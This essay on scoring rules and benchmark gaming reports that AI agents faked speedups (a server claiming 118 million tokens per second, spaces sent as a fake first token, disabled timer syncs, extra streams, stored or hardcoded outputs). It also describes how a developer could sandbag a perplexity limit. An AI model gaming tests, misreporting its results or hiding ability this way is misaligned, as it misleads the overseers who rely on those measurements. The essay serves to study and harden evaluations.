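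Anyone would notice an infinite perplexity, and Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions. Suppose a developer picks a set of tokens that make up 0.5 per cent of the test text and lowers the probability of each to e^(−40), about 4 in a billion billion. These tokens now add

0.005 × 40 = 0.2 nats

to the average loss, apart from the small amount that they would have cost anyway. If OpenAI's figures are in nats, that would move a model from 0.76 to 0.96, between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, 0.2 nats is nine years of progress, and at the pace of 2026 it is about 15 months. The developer only has to subtract about 40 from the logits of the chosen tokens during the test. Deleting that line of code afterwards restores the original model.

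A list of the individual token losses would reveal this, since one token in 200 would have a loss near 40. A median or trimmed average would also remove the effect of those tokens. But the developer can get nearly the same increase without any extreme values. If the tested model uses its real forecast 82 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a token at random, each token's probability stays at least 0.82 times its former value. No token's loss rises by more than 0.2, and most rise by about that much. To someone who sees only the losses, this looks like a weaker model whose forecasts are slightly less confident everywhere.

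Developers can also change a model's loss per token by changing its tokenizer. Suppose a model has a total loss of 24 nats on a passage of code. If its tokenizer splits the passage into 30 tokens, the loss is 0.8 nats per token. If a tokenizer with longer tokens splits it into 24 and the total loss stays the same, the loss is 1.0 nats per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A naive comparison would make Anthropic appear closer to any fixed limit than it is. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes this distortion.

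### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. First, a developer can game the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, as the Japanese news site oaoage reports in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Second, pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Third, a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

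In these figures, a lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A developer could therefore get around a limit on loss either by gaming the measure or by honestly staying within the limit while producing much more capable models.

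Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve alongside the argument. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A common limit would need a common test, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

Keeping that dataset secret would help less than it usually does. In an ordinary test, secrecy stops entrants from training on the answers to inflate their scores, but a developer who wants a bad score can make the model avoid the letter Z without seeing the test. Secrecy would still stop a developer from training a model to recognize the test documents and do badly only on those.

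### The case for a limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They consider perplexity less open to gaming than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it is at least a definite number. They expect people would notice egregious gaming and could then amend the standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric to create limits around. Mowshowitz agrees that it is useful but objects that it covers only pretraining and that differences in tokenizers and data make it hard to compare across companies.

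Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit could slow progress, using reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose over time, at 52 per cent of the pace of the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, even a perfectly enforced limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold fully, since developers under a limit would put more effort into everything else.

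The wider debate is about whether and how to slow AI development. Larsen and colleagues want to slow it now, but they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods under a limit and could make rapid gains if someone lifted or broke the limit.

### Auditing a high loss

Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance with the proposal, and Larsen and colleagues support it on the condition that a reasonable third party does. In reply, Kaplan raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief. In Parameter Golf, a stranger could find a wrong denominator within hours because the code was public. The leading companies keep their code private, so only people with special access could find such an error there.

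Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, looking for anything like the missing Z. The auditors might also train the model a little further, to bring out any ability the company had deliberately hidden.

Further training should work well against the tricks above. The slope of log loss with respect to the logit does not fade at tiny probabilities, so training would steadily move tokens pushed down to e^(−40) back toward their proper probabilities. The random 18 per cent is even easier to remove, because an auditor would need to adjust only one number, the share of random choices. If the code blocks a token outright, its probability is exactly zero and the loss is infinite when it occurs. This is the easiest case to notice, but there is no slope to follow, so training cannot bring the token back until someone reads the code and removes the block.

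Auditors would have more trouble with choices that a company might make for ordinary reasons. Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. They also mention unusual tokenizers and training data that worsen perplexity in a way that further training cannot easily reverse. A model trained to fill in missing words might be highly capable despite a poor next-token loss, and its developer could have chosen that method because it works better. Before auditors could call that gaming, the standard would have to specify which training objectives it covers and how much further training a model gets before its loss counts.

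## AI agents scored by speedup

An AI agent trying to speed up a program usually writes the code being timed, so it has more ways to affect its score than a forecaster does. In *InferenceBench*, each agent gets a graphics processor and two hours to build a server for the language model Mistral-7B. *InferenceBench* tests 15 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. Every configuration attempted each of four scenarios three times, for a total of 180 runs. One scenario measures the wait for the first token, another the time per later token, and a third the number of requests handled per second. The fourth combines all three measures. The score is the speedup over a plain server built with the machine-learning library PyTorch, and the paper calls it "naturally unbounded".

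A server must pass two checks before its speed counts. First, it must correctly answer at least 95 per cent as many questions as the plain server does on a 500-question multiple-choice test, which stops an agent from gaining speed by making the model much less accurate. Then a judge, itself an AI agent, reads the transcript, launch scripts and logs to look for forbidden tricks, such as returning prewritten text or swapping in a smaller model. A run that fails either check, or leaves no working server, is scored as a 1× speedup.

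Of the 180 runs, 117 passed both gates, 34 failed or never finished the accuracy test, 18 left no usable server, and the judge flagged 11 (6.1 per cent).

### 118 million tokens per second

The most extreme case came from OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, in the scenario that rewards fast generation of long replies. The plain server takes 41 milliseconds per token, and the best agent averaged 3.41. GPT-5.3 Codex's server reported 6.4 nanoseconds per token, a speedup of about 6.4 million, and a throughput of 118 million tokens per second. A graphics processor needs far longer than 6.4 nanoseconds just to start a computation. The server returned text in the format the evaluator expected without generating the full reply.

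It also passed the accuracy gate. The plain server had answered 128 of the 500 questions correctly, which put the threshold at 121.6, and this server answered 122 correctly. It would have failed with one more mistake. Guessing among ten options would have produced about 50 correct answers, so the server was not answering at random.

Only the judge kept this run out of the results. GPT-5.3 Codex at this setting scored 4.86× overall, which is the geometric mean of its averages in the four scenarios. If the false speedup had counted, its overall score would have been about 134×. The best agent scored 8.08×, and an automatic search over the settings of a standard serving program scored 11.53×.

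In two other runs, the agents used a subtler trick in the scenario that measures the wait for the first token. The server sent a single space as soon as a request arrived, before reading the prompt. This cut the measured wait from 840 milliseconds on the plain server to less than 3, a speedup of at least 280 times. The server then returned a real answer, so an accuracy test could not detect the trick. The two agents used different models, and one left a code comment identifying the fake first chunk.

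The judge seems fairly reliable. A second AI judge mostly agreed with it (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). People who checked 50 runs by hand found that the judge had missed one violation and had not wrongly flagged any runs. Longer runs may lead to more cheating. When the designers gave three Claude models up to eight hours, the scores of the two stronger ones fell slightly after the second hour, partly because more runs ended with an invalid server. The judge had flagged some of those runs, but the designers do not report how many for each time limit.

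### Three cases from 2025

Most earlier cases involve kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, a model has to write a kernel that does the same job as a piece of PyTorch code, but faster. The test program runs the kernel and the PyTorch code on random inputs, compares their outputs, and then times both.

On February 20, 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels by having language models rewrite the best ones so far. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and speedups of 50× or more on some operations. The company advertised gains of 10 to 100×. Outsiders could not reproduce them, and by February 24 Sakana had conceded that the system had found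 "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

KernelBench was easy to exploit because its test program ran the PyTorch version first and the new kernel second. A kernel could therefore reuse the finished answer instead of computing it, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out. In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which includes examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120×.

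In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning with speedup as the reward. A graphics processor can run several queues of commands, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. The model learned to run the work in extra streams. In the first version of the experiment, 82 of the 250 kernels did this, and the overall speedup was 18×. Li and colleagues then made the timer wait for every stream and now report a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×. If the other 168 kernels had averaged 3.12× in the first version, the 82 must have averaged about 48×.

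The model also shrank the problem it had to solve, and it stored results and returned them when a later input had the same memory address. GitHub users found another shortcut, in which the kernel returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after timing had ended.

Li and colleagues tested any speedup above 3× again on another processor, which catches random noise but not the extra-stream trick. They also had a second model inspect the code whenever the reward jumped, and they smoothed the reward:

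smoothed reward = clip((r − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5)

Here r is the speedup, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They chose 1.5 because they consider a 1.5× speedup significant, but the limit is in standard deviations from the mean, so the speedup it corresponds to varies with μ and σ. None of their comparisons omits the smoothing, so its effect is unknown.

In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had interfered with the timing of a task that rewarded fast kernels. The model's code found the correct answer already computed in the running test program and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the clock wait for the graphics processor to finish. METR found cheating in 30.4 per cent of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Ulurmak and Kurban caution in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that such cases come from particular tasks and set-ups and do not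 show how often leading models cheat in general.

### Audits of kernel benchmarks in 2026

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) tested seven recent models on KernelBench and counted the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts at each task. One task was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374×.

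The researchers then tightened the test by also running each kernel on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and by letting the PyTorch version use a fast arithmetic mode that ordinary users can turn on with one command. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, which is slower than PyTorch. Most of the drop came from correcting the baseline, which had been too slow and had inflated the score without any cheating. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster baseline alone cut the score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the extra inputs lowered it only to 0.85×. On single operations, the extra inputs cut it from 1.37× to 1.17×.

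False speedups still occur. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents that could see the whole project sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000×, and some kernels could return stored outputs after the first run. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions. Li and colleagues had found that instructions alone were not enough and that the timer also had to change.

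*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) replaces speedup with a score meant to stay between 0 and 1. Software estimates the shortest time, Tₘᵢₙ, in which the hardware could do the job. With T for the kernel's time and T_b for the baseline's,

score = (T_b − Tₘᵢₙ) / (T + T_b − 2Tₘᵢₙ)

A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. But the formula has no upper bound. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel measured at 1 microsecond would score 50, and the score goes to infinity as the measured time approaches zero. To keep scores from exceeding 1, any measured time below the hardware limit triggers an audit.

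The benchmark's designers still caught agents cheating by hiding work on other streams or in background threads, storing results, and overwriting the timing functions. A limit on the score didn't prevent cheating. But the test program reports running times and computes the scores afterwards, so the agents may just have been trying to lower the time.

### Numerical loopholes

Programs that search for solutions also exploit the limited precision of numerical checks. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with the help of language models, on 67 mathematical problems. One problem asks for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Their checking program accepted distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance, and AlphaEvolve placed many of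 the corners in almost the same spot, which kept the differences within that tolerance. The researchers recommend exact arithmetic, or scoring rules that assume the worst about any uncertainty.

The tolerance in KernelBench has the same weakness. For 16-bit numbers, it accepts any output within 0.01 of the right answer. If every correct value is within 0.01 of zero, a kernel can pass by returning all zeros. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two kernels that passed without doing the required computation. A model wrote them during ordinary sampling, when nobody was training it or searching for a higher score.

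In a much older case, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a short runway or a ship. The simulator penalized large forces on the aircraft. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. They braked so violently that the force overflowed the computer's number format and wrapped around to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle stop.

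### Counting deliberate exploits

A count of exploits depends on how the auditors define one. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, and examined all 2,912 runs. They counted a run as an exploit attempt if the agent's commands made clear that it was trying to raise its score by means other than the engineering the task asked for. The agent had to carry out the action, but attempts that failed or that it later undid still counted. Its stated reasoning could support the finding but wasn't required, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Language models read every transcript, and people checked each finding.

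This produced 38 such runs, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Cole and colleagues left out 11 borderline cases, including agents that briefly edited a local build script. Ten of the 38 are also debatable. In those runs, the task was to write a program that turns drawings into three-dimensional models of parts, and the agents' programs returned stored copies of the public examples. Without those ten, the rate is 1.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, 5.3 per cent, but seven of its 11 attempts were on one task, in which it wrote shortcuts for the public test programs.

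The low count of exploits in OWE-Bench probably owes more to its safeguards than to its bounded scores, which run from 0 to 100 per cent. The grader runs on a separate machine without internet access, collects only the files that the task specifies, and uses its own copy of the checking code. Before accepting a task, the designers also looked for weaknesses by telling agents to get a high score without doing the work. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight exploits of other kinds earned some credit, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero.

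Comparing the rates of 1.3 per cent here and 6.1 per cent in *InferenceBench* therefore reveals little about the effect of a limit. The benchmarks used different tasks and mostly different models. *InferenceBench* also counted the runs its judge flagged, while Cole and colleagues counted every run that contained a deliberate attempt, even if it did not affect the result.

### What the hole and the missing limit each contributed

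All the cases of cheating above required a flaw in the measurement that gave credit for work that wasn't done, but not all of them required an unbounded score.

| Case | Best possible score | Hole |
|---|---|---|
| Fake first token in *InferenceBench* | No limit | A single space counted as a token |
| Extra streams, Li and colleagues | No limit | The timer watched one stream |
| ReLU kernel, Zhang and colleagues | No limit | Every test input was positive |
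| Stored parts, Cole and colleagues | 100 per cent | Copies of public examples earned some credit |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Zero force | Overflow turned a huge force into zero |

Even when a score has no upper limit, a model may cheat to get an ordinary score. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), another project that trained models to write kernels, a small model often copied the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) notes that such a copy runs at about 1× the original speed. But when the model could not write a correct kernel, the copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward, and the training algorithm strongly reinforced them. Switching to a more capable model reduced the problem but did not end it.

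In *InferenceBench*, an unbounded score did no harm when there was no loophole to exploit. The automatic search optimized for the same speedup as the agents but could choose only among documented settings, and it still scored higher overall than every agent.

A successful exploit is worth more when scores have no upper limit. Suppose an agent in *InferenceBench* wants the highest average score and could honestly reach 12×. Cheating might give it 6.4 million, and a run that the judge catches counts as 1×. Cheating would then raise the agent's average score unless the judge caught more than 99.9998 per cent of attempts. If scores could not exceed 50×, catching 78 per cent would be enough to deter it. Nobody has shown that agents reason this way, but training that rewards the average score would favour cheating under the same conditions.

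The size of a false score matters less when selection depends on rank, as it did when Zhang and colleagues counted only the fastest of five kernels. It also matters less in group-relative training, which Li and colleagues used. This method normalizes rewards by the group's standard deviation, so a single false speedup among otherwise equal kernels receives the same advantage whether it is 5× or 500×.

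In CUDA-L1 the size could still matter through the prompts. Each prompt showed the model two earlier kernels with their scores, and the program sorted kernels into groups of similar speed and chose a group with probability

exp((s − μ)/τ) / Σ exp((s − μ)/τ)

where s is the group's average score, μ the mean over all groups, and τ a constant. Li and colleagues subtract μ to keep very large scores from dominating. But subtracting the same number from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. With τ = 1, a group at 100× is e⁹⁸ times as likely to be chosen first as a group at 2×. A false 100× that got past the checks would therefore appear in nearly every prompt, where the model could learn from it.

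Capping a score can also hide evidence of an exploit. A result of 118 million tokens per second is clearly implausible, but under a limit of 50× the same run would have looked like the result of a very good server. Designers who cap scores should therefore keep and check the raw times, as *SOL-ExecBench* does.

None of these studies varied the limit on the score while leaving the same exploit available. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, but they changed the tests and the baseline and kept the unbounded speedup. A direct experiment would train the same model twice with KernelBench's original one-stream timer, once on the raw speedup and once on a speedup capped at 5×, and count the kernels that open extra streams. The cap might make little difference at first, since a false 5× would still beat most legitimate kernels. It should matter more once the model can reach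 5× without cheating, because cheating would then no longer raise its score.

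## Clipping, smoothing and bounded scoring rules

A cap on speedup changes how much an optimizer can gain from a false score. A cap on the log score can do more damage, because it can also give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Programmers usually keep log loss finite by clipping the forecast, capping the penalty, or blending a little uniform probability into the forecast before taking the logarithm. These methods differ by about a line of code, but only clipping keeps honest reporting the best strategy.

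### Clipping the forecast

Suppose the scoring program moves every yes-or-no forecast into the range from η to 1 − η and then computes the log loss. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability q, the expected loss of a scored forecast r has the slope

(r − q) / (r(1 − r))

This is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it, so the loss is lowest when r equals q. A forecaster whose belief lies inside the range therefore minimizes the loss by reporting it. If the belief is below η, the best scored forecast is η, and an honest report is clipped to that value. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves as a lemma that the best allowed forecast is the true probability, moved to the nearest limit if it lies outside the range.

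The clipped score is proper but no longer strictly proper. With η at 0.001, reports of zero, one in a million and one in two thousand all count as one in a thousand, so the forecaster has no reason to choose carefully among them. If a network in training gives a probability of one in a billion to an event that then happens, a small change in its output does not change the clipped loss, so gradient descent does not correct the mistake. Under ordinary log loss, the gradient on the logit would be close to its maximum size and would raise the probability.

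### Capping the penalty

Now suppose the program leaves the forecast alone but never charges more than 5 nats. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) calls this kind of score a cut-off log loss. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 1 per cent chance can expect the following penalties:

honest report: 0.01 × 4.605 + 0.99 × 0.010 = 0.056

report of zero: 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.050

If log loss is capped at 5, a forecaster who thinks an event is very unlikely does better by declaring it impossible. For a small belief q, an honest report has an expected loss of about q(1 − ln q), and a report of zero has an expected loss of 5q. Reporting zero is therefore better when 1 − ln q is greater than 5, which happens when q is below e^(−4), or about 1.8 per cent. The cap only takes effect below e^(−5), or about 0.67 per cent, so forecasters with beliefs between 0.67 and 1.8 per cent gain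 by reporting zero even though the cap would not affect their honest forecasts.

Clipping avoids this because it penalizes a report of zero even when the event does not happen. If the program clips at 0.67 per cent, it scores a report of zero as 0.67 per cent, which gives a loss of 0.0068 nats each time the event fails to occur. Under the cap, a report of zero has no loss in those cases, which are nearly all cases.

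Programs that score forecasts over many classes often cap the penalty implicitly, by raising every probability below some floor, say 0.001, to the floor and leaving the others unchanged. The penalty then can't exceed −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows by counterexample that a log score with this floor is not proper if the program doesn't renormalize the probabilities.

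A forecaster can gain from misreporting under a probability floor because the scored numbers can sum to more than 1. Suppose the floor is 0.001, and a forecaster gives one outcome a 98 per cent chance and ten others 0.2 per cent each. Reporting these probabilities has an expected penalty of 0.144 nats. Reporting the likely outcome as certain lowers the expected penalty to 0.138 nats. The floor still scores each of the other ten outcomes at 0.001, so the scored numbers sum to 1.01. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, even a floor of one in a million lets the numbers sum to 1.049.

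The program can avoid this by setting the probabilities of unlikely outcomes to the floor and scaling down the others until the total is one. This gives the forecaster the best forecast that the floor allows, so misreporting gains nothing. Dividing all the floored probabilities by their sum is nearly as good, but a forecaster who believes an outcome's probability is below the floor can still gain a tiny amount by reporting zero for it.

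### Blending in a uniform forecast

A program can also replace the reported probability r with

s = (1 − ε) r + ε/K

where K is the number of outcomes and ε is a small constant. The penalty −ln s can never exceed −ln(ε/K), and the blended probabilities still sum to one. But the log score now applies to s. Since the log score is strictly proper, the forecaster wants s to equal the true belief q, and solving for the report gives

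r = (q − ε/K) / (1 − ε)

The forecaster should report a probability more extreme than the one they believe. For a yes-or-no question with ε = 0.02, someone who believes 90 per cent should report 90.8 per cent, someone who believes 5 per cent should report 4.1 per cent, and anyone who believes 1 per cent or less should report zero.

Sharpening an honest forecast of 90 per cent to 90.8 lowers the expected loss by only 0.0003 nats. A person might ignore so small a gain, but a network trained on the blended loss will drift toward the sharpened values, and its raw outputs will be overconfident. The remedy is to use the blended value s as the forecast. *Probabilistic supervised learning* prefers to treat the blend as a change to the forecast, because a loss modified in the same way is no longer proper.

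For a yes-or-no question, clipping at 0.67 per cent, capping at 5 nats and blending with ε = 0.0135 all limit the penalty to 5 nats, but the report that minimizes a forecaster's expected penalty can differ between them.

| Belief | Best report under clipping | Under capping | Under blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | anything up to 0.67% | 0 | 0 |

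### The limits on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus combines two of these methods. On yes-or-no questions, it accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. Its baseline score rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50 per cent earns zero and a perfect forecast would earn 100. The limits on probabilities keep this score between −897 and 99.9. As with clipping, someone who believes that an event has a one-in-a-million chance can't do better than to enter 0.1 per cent.

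For continuous quantities, the score uses the logarithm of a density, scaled so that an even forecast over the question's whole range has a density of 1. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, so the log score can't fall below −4.6. An older edition of the FAQ also gave an upper limit of about 35 on the density. Under that limit, a forecast spread evenly over a single interval must cover at least about 3 per cent of the range, which rules out the narrow spikes that make density scores diverge. These limits put continuous baseline scores between −230 and 183. For questions with discrete numerical outcomes, the smallest probability is 0.01 divided by the number of outcomes, or one in 10,000 if there are 100.

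Metaculus describes its continuous score as proper. The algebra for blending shows that it is exactly proper only if the added 0.01 counts as part of the forecast. A forecaster who ignores the addition and believes the density at some point is 0.1 would score slightly better on average by reporting 0.091. The distortion is small and probably worth accepting to limit the score.

Limiting how extreme forecasts can be also protects forecasters from errors in recorded outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that, for questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, clipping extreme forecasts improves the expected log score if some outcomes are recorded wrongly. If an organizer records 1 per cent of outcomes wrongly, an event with a true chance of 0.1 per cent will be recorded as happening about 1.1 per cent of the time. A forecaster who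 reports 0.1 per cent then loses an average of 0.016 nats per question compared with one who reports 1.1 per cent. Under the Brier score, the loss is only 0.0001.

### Scoring rules as sums of decisions

A designer can choose a proper score that is bounded from the start instead of limiting the log score. With three or more outcomes, such a score cannot be local, meaning that it cannot depend only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Infinitely many scores qualify, and for yes-or-no events they differ only in how much weight they give to different decisions.

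Suppose a council grits its roads whenever the forecast chance of frost reaches a threshold c. Gritting on a night without frost wastes c, and failing to grit before a frost costs 1 − c. If the true chance of frost is q, gritting costs c(1 − q) on average and not gritting costs (1 − c)q. Gritting is cheaper exactly when q is greater than c, so an honest forecast leads every council to its cheaper choice, whatever its threshold. A scoring rule can add up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) on each:

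penalty = ∫ (cost at threshold c) × w(c) dc

The sum is proper for any nonnegative weights, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score at each threshold. It is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

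The spherical score is a bounded alternative to the Brier score. It rewards a forecaster with the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of every possible outcome. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares how sharply the three standard scores penalize small errors at different probabilities. This sharpness equals the threshold weight.

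| Score | Weight at threshold c | At c = 1/2 | At c = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | 1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2) | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Log | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 1,001 |

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The spherical score puts more weight on the middle, and MacKay suggests using it for finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased. The log score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1.

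If the event happens, the forecaster pays 1 − c for every threshold above the forecast r. With the Brier weight this gives, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works out,

∫ from r to 1 of 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − r)²

With the log weight, the factor 1 − c cancels:

∫ from r to 1 of dc/c = −ln r

This integral diverges as r approaches zero because, under the log score, every tenfold range of small thresholds contributes ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and there are infinitely many such ranges above zero. Thresholds between one in ten million and one in a million contribute as much as those between one in a hundred and one in ten, although they cover an interval only 0.0000009 wide. Under the Brier score, all the thresholds below one in a million together contribute only 0.000002.

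*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the log weight has no finite total, which is enough to show that the log score is unbounded. Calling an event impossible when it happens incurs a penalty of 1 − c at every threshold c, and calling it certain when it doesn't happen incurs a penalty of c. The two worst penalties therefore add up to the total weight, which is 2 for the Brier score and infinite for the log score, so a proper score for yes-or-no events is bounded exactly when its total weight is finite.

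Designers can choose the weight to suit the decision. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents on how well they predict their own success. It compares a log score clipped at one in a million with the Brier score and with a bounded rule whose weight at threshold c is proportional to c(1 − c)³. This weight peaks at 1/4, and the emphasis on lower thresholds penalizes agents more for predicting success and then failing. The choice of rule can change which forecaster ranks first, since *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* observes that proper scores often rank the same forecasts differently.

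If a continuous quantity must lie between a and b, its CRPS is at most b − a, since each of the Brier scores it adds up is at most 1. For example, the CRPS of a temperature forecast between −10 and 40 degrees is at most 50 degrees. Even on a bounded range, the fair CRPS doesn't penalize an ensemble member for being wrong if all the other members equal the observation.

A designer who cares mainly about heat can restrict the integral to values above 30 degrees. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) points out that the CRPS stays proper under natural weightings of this kind, whereas the log score does not. If an organizer counts log loss double on hot days, a forecaster who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of a hot day gets the best expected score by reporting 18 per cent.

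### What bounded rules give up

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.998 and 0.999998, while their log penalties are 6.9 and 13.8 nats. The Brier gap of 0.002 is about what a forecaster gains by moving from 50 to 50.2 per cent on another question that resolves yes. An average Brier score over many ordinary questions is therefore almost useless for telling who judges rare disasters better.

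The Brier score can favour the more dangerous of two errors. Its expected excess penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points this out for rare events. If the true chance of an earthquake is one in 1,000, a forecaster who calls it impossible does better on average than one who says one in 400, though most people who need to prepare for earthquakes would rather have the second forecast.

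*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends the log score for decisions about unlikely events with serious consequences. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends it to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

It's also possible to keep the logarithm at one end only. MacKay describes a score for earthquake forecasts that pays

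1 − r if no earthquake happens, and 1 − r + ln r if one does

This rule's threshold weight is 1/c, which diverges at zero but not at one. A forecaster who raises the forecast from one in a million to one in ten loses about a tenth of the usual score, but if an earthquake happens, the logarithmic penalty is 2.3 instead of 13.8. A false alarm made with complete certainty loses only the usual score of 1. If an earthquake happens after a forecast of zero, the score is still minus infinity, and MacKay would probably forbid such a forecast.

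### Rewarding a model for its stated confidence

These choices have become practical ones for developers who train language models to say how sure they are. Training for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing and leaves models overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence c along with its answer and used the reward

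reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One might worry that the model would deliberately answer wrongly and state a confidence of zero, since its calibration would then be perfect. That strategy earns exactly zero. If the model instead makes an honest attempt with probability p of being right, its best confidence is p, and its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

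An answer with any real chance of being right therefore scores higher than one that is certain to be wrong, and a better answer always scores higher than a worse one.

A log term changes this. With weight λ on the log score, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is

p + λ [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

For small p this is about p(1 − λ(1 − ln p)). Since −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the expression is negative for small enough p at any positive weight λ. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns zero, so it scores higher than some honest attempts.

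| Weight λ on the log term | Giving up beats trying when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.19 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.012% |

Clipping the stated confidence between η and 1 − η removes the incentive to give up if the weight is small enough. A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest allowed confidence, which requires

λ ln((1 − η)/η) ≤ 1

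If η is 0.001, the weight can be at most 0.145. A weight of 1 would require clipping confidence at 27 per cent, so the model could no longer report very low confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed both of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, which made the correct answers to those questions uncertain. They then tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

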